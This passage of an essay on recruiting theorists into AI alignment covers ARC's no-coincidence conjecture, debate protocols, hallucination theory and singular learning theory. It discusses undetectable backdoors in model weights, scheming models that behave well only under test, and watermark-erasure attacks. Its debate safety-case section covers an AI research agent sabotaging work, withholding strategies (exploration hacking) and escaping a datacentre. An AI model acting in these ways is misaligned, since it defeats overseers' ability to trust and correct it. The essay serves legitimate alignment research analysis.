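It also drew in other theorists, including Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn, Or Zamir and Boaz Barak, who have studied watermarks that would survive paraphrasing, perhaps by marking the ideas rather than the words. Some of their results are negative. In 2023 Barak and several co-authors showed that, under plausible assumptions, an attacker can erase any watermark without spoiling the text. The attacker must be able to judge an output's quality and make small random changes that usually preserve that quality. Such a result is useful to a government considering relying on watermarks.

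### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has given theorists a much more ambitious problem. Christiano's question about networks that never produce a dangerous output is a version of a conjecture that ARC formulated in 2023 and published in 2025. The conjecture grew out of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect somebody to find out why.

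The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes this precise for reversible circuits, which turn a string of bits into another string of the same length, with no two inputs giving the same output. For a circuit C on 3n bits, let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. As in Christiano's version, a circuit that behaves randomly should have about 2ⁿ exceptions to P(C), and the chance that it has none is roughly e^(−2ⁿ). When n is 10, that chance is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵, so having no exceptions would be the outrageous coincidence.

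The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program V, running in polynomial time, which reads a circuit together with a hint and has two properties:

- For every circuit C for which P(C) is true, some hint of reasonable length (polynomial in the size of C) makes V accept.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no hint makes V accept.

The hint identifies the structure behind the coincidence. V is more lenient than a proof checker because it may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as it accepts few random circuits. If the 99 per cent were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP, which would mean, roughly, that whenever no input to a circuit has a certain effect, there is a short proof that none does.

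The conjecture matters for reading a network's weights because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to explain everything a network does, well enough to predict failures that have never shown up in tests. A trained network predicts text far better than a random one, and ARC thinks this too is a coincidence that must have an explanation in the weights. ARC says its whole agenda depends partly on its belief in the conjecture, and that it might change direction if the conjecture were refuted.

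As of mid-November 2026, ARC's list of publications gave no sign that anyone had settled the conjecture. A complete proof or disproof may be out of reach. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because they can't rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. An unconditional disproof would show that NP and coNP differ, because if they were equal, short proofs of P(C) would always exist, V could check them, and the conjecture would be true. It would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in theoretical computer science. A disproof that relied on standard cryptographic assumptions seems more likely, and would probably be enough to worry ARC.

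Outsiders have made some progress on questions related to the conjecture. The post *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. Aaronson and John Dunbar, then an undergraduate at the University of Texas, worked out when the question makes sense for neural networks. Many random networks give nearly the same output whatever the input, so it is unsurprising if they never produce a particular result. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), they found that the outputs of very wide random networks are nearly independent exactly when the activation function, the simple operation that each artificial neuron applies, is non-linear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative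 numbers with zero, fails this test unless it is shifted down. Their derivation relies on an approximation from theoretical physics, and the networks may need to be exponentially wide. They took no position on whether the conjecture is true.

Insiders developed ARC's conjecture, and the recruited theorist carefully clarified it. That is a respectable contribution, but ARC had not worked directly on the conjecture for some time when it published the clarification.

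### Estimating what a network will do

Most of ARC's recent effort has gone into a more practical question, which is how to estimate from a model's weights how often it will do something catastrophic. If that happens once in a billion uses, a developer who tests the model a million times will probably see nothing.

Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains the approach with an example from number theory. Suppose somebody wants to know whether numbers below 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors, and in a sample of a thousand finds 520 with an even count and 480 with an odd count. They could conclude that even leads by 4 percentage points across the whole range. ARC would instead start by assuming that even and odd counts are equally common and that different numbers are unrelated. The sample is then evidence only about the thousand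 numbers in it, so the estimated lead for the whole range is 40 out of about a billion. If this estimate were badly wrong, ARC would look for a structural reason and build it in. The rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour, which matters when a model might behave well only because it is being tested.

ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than sampling does. It starts with the statistics of the inputs (their average, spread and finer features of their distribution) and calculates how each layer changes them. But its guarantee holds on average over networks with random weights, for inputs that follow a bell curve. Trained networks aren't random, and ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of learned structure. It has failed to explain even the tiny trained networks in its own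 AlgZoo collection to its own standard.

Experiments on small language models have had mixed results. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests of several methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs from transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) with one to four layers. In the underlying paper, Hilton and Gabriel Wu found that all the main methods beat simple sampling. The best used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely. The method closest to ARC's ideal, which extrapolates from the network's internal activity, did less well.

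Cryptography suggests a deeper obstacle. In 2022 Goldwasser and co-authors argued that, for certain kinds of machine learning model, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will find, assuming that some well-studied problems are hard. Gunn, Christ and Neekon Vafa have since pointed out technical issues with the argument. Even so, most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does. If a network's weights could end up scrambled like that, reading them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's answer is to watch the network throughout training and record each new piece of structure as it appears.

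Eric Neyman of ARC also asked whether a short digest could replace the full record of training. Aaronson proposed a possible counterexample. Let x be the training record, a very long number, and let the finished "model" be the remainder when bˣ is divided by N, where N is the product of two large primes. Anyone who has x can easily calculate the remainder for cˣ too, for any other suitable number c. A short digest of x would work just as well, but nobody knows how to compute it without factoring N. So a model may have properties that are easy to work out from its full training record but not from any usable summary. The example is artificial, and a quantum computer would break it, but it shows how quickly a theorist can find a flaw in a plausible idea.

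ARC's plan has other gaps. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi pointed out that a system that searches for explanations will concentrate on whatever makes a model perform well. Scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, might not affect performance during training, so the explanation could leave it out. ARC replied in 2026 that it had much clearer and bolder answers to most of his questions than a year earlier.

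In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks good explanations very probably exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. This is a modest claim from the person running the project, but he argues that few other projects of similar size offer as much.

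Outsiders can do some of this work. ARC believes academics could work on the kinds of network or computation they already understand, and it has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. It can't yet delegate the harder problem of dealing with realistic data, because that requires too much background knowledge.

### Debate without obfuscation

The debate researchers have proved a theorem aimed at the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false claim with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. Every step looks plausible, and neither debater knows where the error is. The honest opponent can be quite sure the conclusion is false and still lose, because the rules require pointing to the bad step and a random guess has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

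In June 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a protocol called prover-estimator debate that changes what the opponent has to do. It works as follows:

1. The prover breaks the main claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
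4. The two debate that claim in the same way, and so on, until they reach a question simple enough for a human to judge.

In the example, the estimator can cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the mistake. It can give every step a probability of 99.9 per cent. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37 per cent chance of being sound (0.999 to the power of 1,000). The prover can't gain by challenging a step, because the prover doesn't know which one is wrong either, and 99.9 per cent is a fair estimate for a step chosen at random.

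According to the theorem, an honest debater can win under this protocol with about as much computation as a dishonest one. The theorem assumes that people judge the simplest questions correctly and that the argument for a true claim is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn the conclusion. The 1,000-step argument would not be stable even if every step were correct. Raising the probability of each step from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent would raise the probability of the whole from 37 to about 90 per cent, so an estimator's errors could be almost too small to notice and still get a true claim wrongly rejected.

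Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Long mathematical proofs often look unstable because one false lemma can ruin them, while a conclusion that rests on several independent lines of evidence looks stable. Training would also have to reach the honest strategies that the theorem describes. Resolution says that debate is useless if its safe outcomes exist in theory but practical training can't reach them. The paper is purely theoretical, and companies have not adopted prover-estimator debate for training their leading models.

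This was a collaboration between an alignment researcher and theorists from outside the field. Irving helped invent AI debate in 2018. Brown-Cohen trained as a complexity theorist and Piliouras was an established game theorist before each joined Google DeepMind. The division of labour makes sense because Irving knew which flaw mattered and his co-authors knew a great deal about proofs and games. It is probably the best example so far of what recruitment is meant to do, though its practical value is still unproven.

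### Why language models hallucinate

Adam Tauman Kalai, later a founder of RESI, produced his most widely discussed safety result while at OpenAI. In 2023 he and Santosh Vempala, a theoretical computer scientist at Georgia Tech, proved that a language model with well-calibrated probabilities must sometimes make up facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, their 2025 paper with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, extended the argument.

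The authors set out to explain why a model that has learned fluent English will confidently give the wrong date for a stranger's birthday. Part of their answer is a reduction, a standard technique in theoretical computer science. If a model could generate only true statements, it could also be used to tell true statements from false ones. Generating is therefore at least as hard as classifying, and the authors showed that the rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the error rate on a related true-or-false task. Birthdays follow no pattern, so nobody can reliably classify an unfamiliar one.

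They also gave a way to estimate the error rate, using an idea that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed to estimate how much a sample has missed. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This bound assumes that the facts are arbitrary and that the model's probabilities roughly match its training data. It doesn't rule out teaching the model to say "I don't know" in a later stage of training.

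The second part of the paper explains why developers often fail to do that. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model scores best by always guessing. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75 per cent confident, and deducting three points for a mistake. For a threshold of t, the penalty is t/(1−t). If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1−p)·t/(1−t), which is positive only when p is greater than t.

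OpenAI's announcement of the paper compared two of the company's models on a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. The older model did slightly better on the usual measure, which counts only correct answers.

This result is closer to practice than anything from ARC or MIRI, but it explains a problem and recommends a scoring rule rather than offering a new way to train a model. The rule changes developers' incentives only if the people who run influential benchmarks adopt it. Economists have also long known that the right penalties elicit honest probabilities. The theorists' contribution was to show that some errors are statistically unavoidable in a model that must always answer, and to separate those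 from errors that bad scoring encourages.

### The geometry of learning

Singular learning theory began with the statistician Sumio Watanabe, who wasn't working on alignment. Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei helped apply it to neural networks and then to alignment.

Statisticians usually judge a model's complexity largely by counting its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This works badly for neural networks, in which many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. Watanabe's theory instead uses the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how quickly the set of nearly perfect settings shrinks as the allowed error, ε, gets smaller. If the network's error near its best setting is w², where w is the distance from that setting, then keeping the error below ε means keeping w within √ε, and λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, the limit is the fourth root of ε, and λ is 1/4. Reducing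 ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first region by a factor of 100 but the second by a factor of only 10. The second solution is simpler in the sense that it takes less precision to specify.

For an ideal Bayesian learner with n training examples, Watanabe showed that the preferred solution is approximately the one with the smallest nL + λ·ln(n), where L is the solution's average error and λ is its learning coefficient. Suppose a crude solution has an error 0.001 higher than an accurate one, but a learning coefficient that is lower by 10. The crude solution is preferred until n reaches about 117,000, and the accurate one is preferred after that. A learner could therefore change its behaviour quite suddenly as it sees more data. This suggests that alignment researchers might be able to tell when a network is about to learn a new kind of behaviour, and intervene.

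Murfet, Wei and their collaborators developed a way to estimate a local version of λ in real networks, by making small random changes to the trained parameters and measuring the effect on the error. They and others at Timaeus then used it to identify stages in the training of small language models, some of which coincided with the appearance of recognisable abilities. In 2025 Philipp Alexander Kreer and colleagues used related mathematics to estimate how each training example affects a model's later behaviour. Their method works on networks with billions of parameters, and at the time it matched or beat the best alternatives at predicting the effects of retraining a network on different data.

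This tool works on models large enough to be interesting. But Watanabe's theorems are about Bayesian learning, which real training only resembles. The experiments show that the estimates are often useful anyway, but not how far to trust them on a new kind of model. Even the theory's supporters at Resolution expect it to provide only half of what alignment needs. They think it might show when to intervene in training (the "knobs"), but not what behaviour to aim for (the "settings").

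Murfet's case is encouraging for recruiters because he brought in mathematics that few people in alignment knew and turned it into methods that others can run. But this took years, and he gave up a permanent post to do it, so a semester-long visitor is unlikely to achieve the same.

### Has any of this reached frontier models?

Resolution concedes that none of the theory nonprofits has yet changed frontier systems, and it calls the difficulty of doing so within the next two or three years immense. It had a reason to emphasise this, because it was arguing for a new and much larger organisation. But its judgement also covers Timaeus, where several of its founders came from, and nothing in the record of ARC, MIRI or Timaeus contradicts it.

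The admission doesn't cover theorists inside companies, who have come closer to affecting products. The watermark and the work on hallucination both started at OpenAI, and both dealt with problems that current models already had. The researchers could see what the models did, and someone at the company had a reason to care about the answer. Even so, OpenAI declined to use the watermark.

The most influential contribution from anyone with this kind of background may be reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits Christiano with inventing the method, which became a standard way to make language models follow instructions. Christiano studied theoretical computer science as a doctoral student and had attended MIRI's 2012 workshop. He and his collaborators, including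 Irving in the later work, established the method largely by experiment. His theoretical training evidently didn't prevent this, but he had been thinking about alignment for years and was willing to put proofs aside.

The largest test of recruitment so far, UK AISI's Alignment Project, has barely begun, and the information AISI published about its grants in February 2026 describes only plans. Some of the ideas predate the grants. For example, Eva Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had already developed an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, and their grant is to test it on larger models. If it works, AISI will deserve credit for the test but not for the optimiser.

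ARC may have an answer sooner. Christiano describes its current plan as a specific bet that experiments can prove wrong. He thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

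## Do theorists steer alignment toward solvable but peripheral problems?

A theorist can prove an original and difficult result that makes no AI system safer. Critics of recruiting theorists worry that this will happen often, and that nobody will notice because each step looks like ordinary good research.

Theorists might steer alignment toward peripheral problems without anyone deciding to. Suppose someone asks how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do. The question is too vague to prove anything about, so a theorist replaces it with a precise one. This is sensible, and the theorist's career also requires it, because referees and hiring committees can tell whether a proof is right and whether the technique is new, but usually can't tell whether the result matters for AI. The next paper weakens an assumption or improves a bound, and cites the first paper for its motivation.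 After a few rounds, a student can do well in the area while knowing only the precise question, and nobody is working on the original one.

### How the debate problem changed

Research on debate has taken some of these steps. Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 to help people judge answers they couldn't check themselves. Their analysis assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, set a more realistic goal. The honest debater should need little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements should stay fixed however large the problem is. People could then give feedback on an AI-written contract of any length by reading a few sentences of it. In the mathematics, the human judge became an oracle, a device that answers any question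 in a single step.

Later theorists could work on the oracle without thinking much about the human. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites the debate papers alongside older results on Boolean circuits and communication complexity. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater and presents its results as extending a known class of interactive proofs to computations that consult an oracle, which a complexity theorist could value whether or not the oracle is a person.

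But experiments have also brought theorists back to problems that arise in practice. Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it turned up in trials of debate. The 2023 protocol avoided it by making debaters write out their whole argument, which lost much of debate's efficiency, and the 2025 protocol was an attempt to restore it. So a failure seen in trials shaped what theorists tried to prove for years afterwards. It probably mattered that Irving, who had helped pose the original question, co-wrote both later papers.

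### The median researcher

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks that most of the field has already drifted toward solvable but peripheral problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get a model to report what it knows, even when the sensors people rely on may have been tampered with. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, produces some small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. His results are easy to see, but it is very hard to measure whether they help humanity survive. Wentworth argues that as this pattern repeats, the field fills with people like Bob.

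Wentworth also describes a researcher, Carol, who notices the hardest part of a problem, can't see how to start, and retreats to an easier version almost by reflex. She can always justify this afterwards, for instance by saying that the easier version is a useful first step.

Wentworth argues that the best researchers can't correct this, because the ideas that spread through a field are the ones that appeal to its typical member. Some psychologists knew for decades that their colleagues' statistics were poor, but the typical psychologist didn't, so bad studies spread. A funder who can't judge the work asks the experts, and in a field full of Bobs, most of the experts are Bobs. Good research would still exist, but newcomers and funders would struggle to find it. Wentworth expects government money to make this worse, since the politicians in charge understand the subject least. He has said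 he would prefer no funding to public funding, partly because he also expects public money to speed up AI.

This argument is strongest where typical researchers can't recognise better work. It is weaker in aircraft design, where a typical engineer can see whose aircraft fly. Machine learning is a huge field with plenty of public money, and it makes progress because experiments expose bad ideas. In theoretical alignment work, any trained mathematician can check that a proof is valid, but very few people can judge whether its conclusion is relevant to a real AI system. A wave of theorists could therefore make the field's proofs more rigorous without making its results more relevant.

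Wentworth assumes that most alignment research is misdirected and doesn't try to show how much. A later reviewer of his essay replied that much of what he condemns is sensible prioritisation of tractable problems. Wentworth doesn't oppose recruitment, but he wants to recruit different people. He blames the student clubs that supply the field with ordinary science undergraduates, and wants people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, who he says tend to see a way into the hard problems. He would like them to form a community largely separate from the existing one. That might protect them from the existing community's bad habits, but it would also cut them off from the people who know what has already failed.

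### Too vague or too hard

A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* complained that many open problems in alignment are either ill-defined or intractable, and a working mathematician agreed.

Intractable alignment problems often concern arbitrary computer programs. Programs vary so much that mathematicians can prove very little about all of them at once, and they make progress by studying more structured kinds. Agent foundations has involved proofs about programs since it began.

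One ill-defined problem is how to reason about counterlogicals, which are suppositions that contradict logic or mathematics. For example, an agent choosing between two actions might want to know what would happen if its program returned "left", when the program can only return "right". That situation is impossible, so someone has to decide what would make an answer good before anyone can prove that an answer is good. The commenter thought deciding that would take philosophical progress.

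Mathematicians can avoid both difficulties by changing the problem. They can restrict themselves to well-structured programs, but this might exclude everything that resembles a neural network. They can also write down a tidy list of properties that counterlogicals should have, but the list might describe something that no agent needs. Such simplifications become dangerous when nobody has a plan for removing them. ARC simplified its problem by starting with random networks, and it is trying to move beyond them.

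Precise questions are no longer scarce, but someone still has to work out which ones are worth answering. In the same discussion, the creator of a public collection called Math for AI Safety reported that Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of open problems while he was writing a survey for mathematicians.

### Solving the visible problems first

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, raises a worry that applies even to important problems. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise it, and so are unlikely to deploy a system until it appears solved. His examples include models that help terrorists build biological weapons. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy a system without solving it.

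Suppose a legible problem would keep a company from deploying its system until 2032, and researchers would solve an illegible one in 2031. If extra work solves the legible problem by 2029, the company deploys two years before the illegible one is solved. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have little value or even do harm. He thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

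The argument depends on leaders waiting to deploy AI until problems are solved. Several readers doubted that they would, and one pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's Grok chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". Dai replied that his argument still applies to whichever problems do delay deployment. That is a fair reply, but there may be few such problems.

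Another reader argued that legible problems are often the ones researchers can make progress on, because experiments can demonstrate them. Dai had been uneasy when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic. The reader answered that without Carlsmith's help, the document describing how Anthropic's models should behave would be worse, and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. Dai acknowledges that solving a legible problem can be a prerequisite for solving a less legible one, a point he attributes to Christiano.

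The implications for theorists are better than they first appear. No company seems to be waiting for a theorem about debate before it releases a model, so proving one is unlikely to bring deployment forward. Theorists are also good at exposing hidden problems, as in the proof that an attacker can erase any watermark under plausible assumptions. By Dai's reasoning, a negative result like this could be worth nearly as much as a solution, as long as someone explains it to decision-makers.

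### Who should choose the questions?

Funders can try to prevent drift by choosing the problems themselves. UK AISI did this when it broke its agenda down by discipline and made relevance one of its selection criteria. But a project can still drift after it is funded. AISI also pays its grantees against agreed milestones, and it is much easier to promise a modest theorem by March than an answer to a question that might not have one. Rewarding punctual results may therefore leave a funder with more theorists working on solvable but peripheral problems.

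Alternatively, people inside alignment can ask the questions and theorists can answer them. Aaronson wants his group in Texas to be "a sort of 'consulting shop'" for theoretical computer science. The person who brings a question knows what the answer is for and can say when a neat solution doesn't serve that purpose, so the theorist doesn't have to judge what matters for safety. Aaronson's quick counterexample to Neyman's idea about summarising training records shows how well this can work.

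However, if insiders misunderstand the problem, theorists who consult for them will give rigorous answers to the wrong questions. Consulting also takes up experienced researchers' time, which is already scarce. In the discussion among mathematicians, one veteran of agent foundations doubted that anyone can point newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter.

Theorists also have a personal reason to believe that theory is useful. One of Aaronson's readers worried that theoretical computer science was being shaped to look important, and asked why proofs would help more than engineering. Aaronson answered that theory had contributed enough in the past, notably to cryptography, to be worth trying. He added that he had never been much of a software engineer, so his other options were probably moral philosophy and political advocacy. His limited options are a good reason for him to work on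 theory, but a funder has more options. Aaronson expects theory to play a smaller role than experiment even where it can help.

A third safeguard is to look for uses that don't depend on the whole programme succeeding. Resolution expects that some ideas from ambitious agendas can improve existing ways of training language models. The prover-estimator paper already recommends giving the two debaters different jobs, asking them for explicit probabilities, and training the critic several times as often as the other debater. An engineer could try all of these next month, whether or not the theorem's assumptions hold. Resolution also wants to use theory and experiment as separate checks on apparent progress.

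### From a theorem to a deployed model

One way to judge whether a theorem is peripheral is to list everything else that must be true for it to make a deployed system safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists most of these conditions for debate. It describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent to do AI research and fears that the agent will sabotage the research, perhaps by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, and then the company resets the datacentre.

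*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a prover at equilibrium gives the right answer with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. If ε is 1 per cent, that is more than 95 per cent of the time. At equilibrium, the prover's strategy is nearly the best it could choose, given that the estimator will respond about as well as it can.

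The main restriction is stability, measured by a number ρ. If each smaller claim has at most a δ chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρδ chance of changing. Suppose a drug works in two thirds of studies. Overturning that majority means reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. For an argument with 1,000 steps that must all be right, ρ is 1,000. When an argument is unstable, the protocol errs towards rejecting it, so the company loses a useful answer but should not accept a false one.

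Even stable arguments can be difficult to use in practice. An honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ at 4 and d at 5, that is 1/4,096, on a scale where the last round alone can be worth 1, and training would have to pick up a reward this small. The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. With ten claims, the factor is about a billion. Strategies that need less computation may exist, but the theorem doesn't provide them.

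The original proof also contained an error, in the way it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, of Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed it, and they are co-authors of the version released in July 2026. This is a clear example of something university theorists do well. But it repaired only the first link in the chain:

| Link | What has to be true | Support |
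|---|---|---|
| Theorem | The prover can split a question into smaller claims that it can answer, and the argument is stable | A proof, but nobody knows how many research questions qualify |
| Training | Training reaches the honest equilibrium | Weak, from results about much simpler games |
| Exploration | The model doesn't avoid strategies that training would reinforce | None yet, only ideas for getting some |
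| Judges | People, and the model trained to imitate them, make few systematic errors | Limited |
| Deployment | Continued training keeps the error rate from rising | A plausible argument, if the company retrains often enough |
| Stakes | A few bad actions can't cause unacceptable harm | Plausible for an isolated datacentre, false for high-stakes uses |

Resolution's warning about safe equilibria that practical training can't reach concerns the training link. Ordinary training might get stuck in a worse equilibrium. A model might also hold back some of its best strategies, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of any guarantee against exploration hacking a major gap.

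Human judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but their shared biases won't. A dishonest debater might also use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument. Prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this, because the judge examines only the final small claim. As of 2025, experiments had found that debate helps judges when the debaters have information the judges lack, but this benefit had not carried over to cases where the information gap was small or absent.

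The last step of the argument is partly arithmetic. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and 0.1 per cent of them are bad, the company should expect about ten bad actions. The company is safe only if sabotage would take considerably more than ten bad actions, even when the agent picks the worst possible moments. Buhl and colleagues assume it does pick those moments, and still conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. They work through only one of the three threats they identify, leaving out malicious code and escape from the datacentre.

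*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes how alignment researchers generally use safety cases. In industries such as aviation, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The paper argues that alignment researchers have borrowed the term but tend to write safety cases to justify systems that already exist. If so, this is another case of researchers replacing the original problem with a tidier one. The criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to most safety cases, because the sketch's main purpose was to find gaps for researchers to fill before anyone built the system.

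Theorists could drift toward solvable but peripheral problems by spending years improving debate protocols. Each paper would be a real improvement, but it would strengthen the part of the case for debate that already has the most support, and no one would learn whether training reaches the equilibrium the protocols rely on. Other kinds of theorist might be more useful, particularly learning theorists, who could study where training ends up.

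### Early signs of drift

A funder could keep a table like this one for each line of research and note which row each new paper changes. It would be a warning sign if several consecutive papers improved only the best-supported row, or if a new assumption appeared that nobody intended to test.

Citations are another clue, though a weak one, since good theory can go unused for decades. If only theorists have cited a result after two or three years, the funder should ask why the people who train models haven't needed it. A more informative test is whether experiments have ever forced the theorists to change their definitions, as the trials of debate did. If they never have, the theory may no longer describe real systems.

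The funder could also find the person who first asked the question and ask what they will do differently now that they have an answer. This is easy when theorists work as consultants. If nobody can name such a person, or the only plan is to write a follow-up paper, theorists are probably now pursuing the question for its own sake.

Funders can also learn from researchers who have given up. Alice learned something valuable when she found she was getting nowhere, but a funder that pays only for results will lose her and keep Bob. If every researcher in a portfolio reports success, the most likely explanation is that the problems were easy. Funders can make it easier to stop by agreeing in advance what would count as failure and promising to support the researcher's next project.

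## Can newcomers work on questions that nobody has made precise?

A theorist who refuses to swap an important question for a solvable one may have to work for years without a precise statement of the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that eminent newcomers can do this, and explained why in *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022), a list of 43 points about why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky has in mind geniuses with "nice legible accomplishments" in fields with tight feedback loops, where people can quickly tell good results from bad. He argues that nobody can pay a group of them $5m each and expect great alignment work. His case rests on three claims:

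- Skill may not transfer. Someone who does brilliant work with fast feedback might do ordinary work without it.
- Money may not buy motivation. These people chose fields where others would notice their talent, which may not be where humanity most needed it.
- Newcomers can't see what matters. They probably don't know where the real difficulties are, and can't tell good alignment work from bad. Yudkowsky says the funders can't either.

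Yudkowsky thinks the lack of feedback is unusually dangerous in alignment, because the first serious failure of a powerful enough system would leave nobody alive to learn from it. But he concedes that very talented people have better odds than a random member of the public, especially if they are in their twenties, are genuinely interested and have done the reading. He also imagines a better-run world in which half the people going into string theory chose alignment instead and made real progress. His objection is mainly to hiring people on their reputations. A less pessimistic funder could accept that objection and still recruit a 26-year-old mathematician who has read the literature and wants to help.

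### Does mathematical skill transfer?

Mathematicians get faster feedback on proofs than on definitions. A referee can find a gap in a proof within months, but it may take a decade to learn whether a new definition was the right one.

Tsimerman told Be Giant that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are "extremely comfortable" where they don't know the answers. Most good mathematicians probably are comfortable there, but not knowing the answer is different from not knowing the question. Tsimerman's prize-winning work helped to prove a conjecture that other people had already stated, so he knew what the proof had to show even though he didn't know how it would go.

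Some theorists have spent much more of their careers formulating questions. When LessWrong users discussed which mathematician to approach about alignment, one preferred Peter Scholze of Bonn to more famous candidates because he had repeatedly brought order to areas of mathematics that lacked a settled framework. For example, Scholze and Dustin Clausen have been rebuilding the notion of a topological space so that it works better with algebra. In the discussion of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, another participant argued that part of a mathematics professor's job is to invent languages for things nobody could previously discuss.

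In *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)*, the institute's founders similarly say they have a record, in cryptography and elsewhere, of taking ideas that looked hopelessly vague, defining them exactly and building working tools on the definitions. They add that definitions and constructions develop together, since a new protocol can reveal the right concept and an impossibility result can show that a problem needs restating.

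This is a better answer to Yudkowsky than Tsimerman's, because it identifies feedback that is available before anyone has settled the question. A theorist proposes a definition, and a colleague looks for a system that satisfies it but is obviously unsafe. Aaronson's shutdown phrase is a small example from alignment, since a model could formally comply with it while still avoiding shutdown. This skill should transfer reasonably well to any problem where people can invent such counterexamples, but less well to problems that appear only in systems far more capable than today's, because people may not think of the counterexample until a system exhibits it.

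When Aaronson announced his move to OpenAI, he told a reader of his blog that a framework for defining alignment would take a whole subfield of computer science. A medal may be weak evidence that someone can build such a framework. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* argues that a lot of good conceptual work in alignment uses only basic mathematics and philosophy. If so, a medallist's technical skill is less of an advantage there than in number theory. Funders would probably learn more from whether someone has introduced definitions that other people went on to use than from a list of hard theorems they have proved.

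### Can money buy interest?

People who want to recruit a genius to alignment usually mention Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA with unusually broad interests. Yudkowsky has said that MIRI would "absolutely pay him" if Tao said he wanted to work on alignment. But whenever Yudkowsky asked about trying something like this, his advisers told him that you can't pay people of Tao's ability to work on problems that don't interest them. He said MIRI already had plenty of evidence that this approach doesn't particularly work with university professors.

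In June 2022 a LessWrong user called P. quoted these remarks and pointed out that, as far as anyone could tell, MIRI hadn't even sent Tao an email. P. drafted one and gave readers a couple of weeks to object. Several did. One said the draft was pushy because it told Tao the problem was urgent without giving him any reason to trust the sender's judgement, and that it should link to technical arguments instead of introductory courses. A reader with a mathematics background warned that Tao gets a steady stream of messages from cranks and would probably take this for another. Others suggested that a professor he might already respect should approach him. P. dropped the plan after hearing that someone with a better chance would soon contact Tao.

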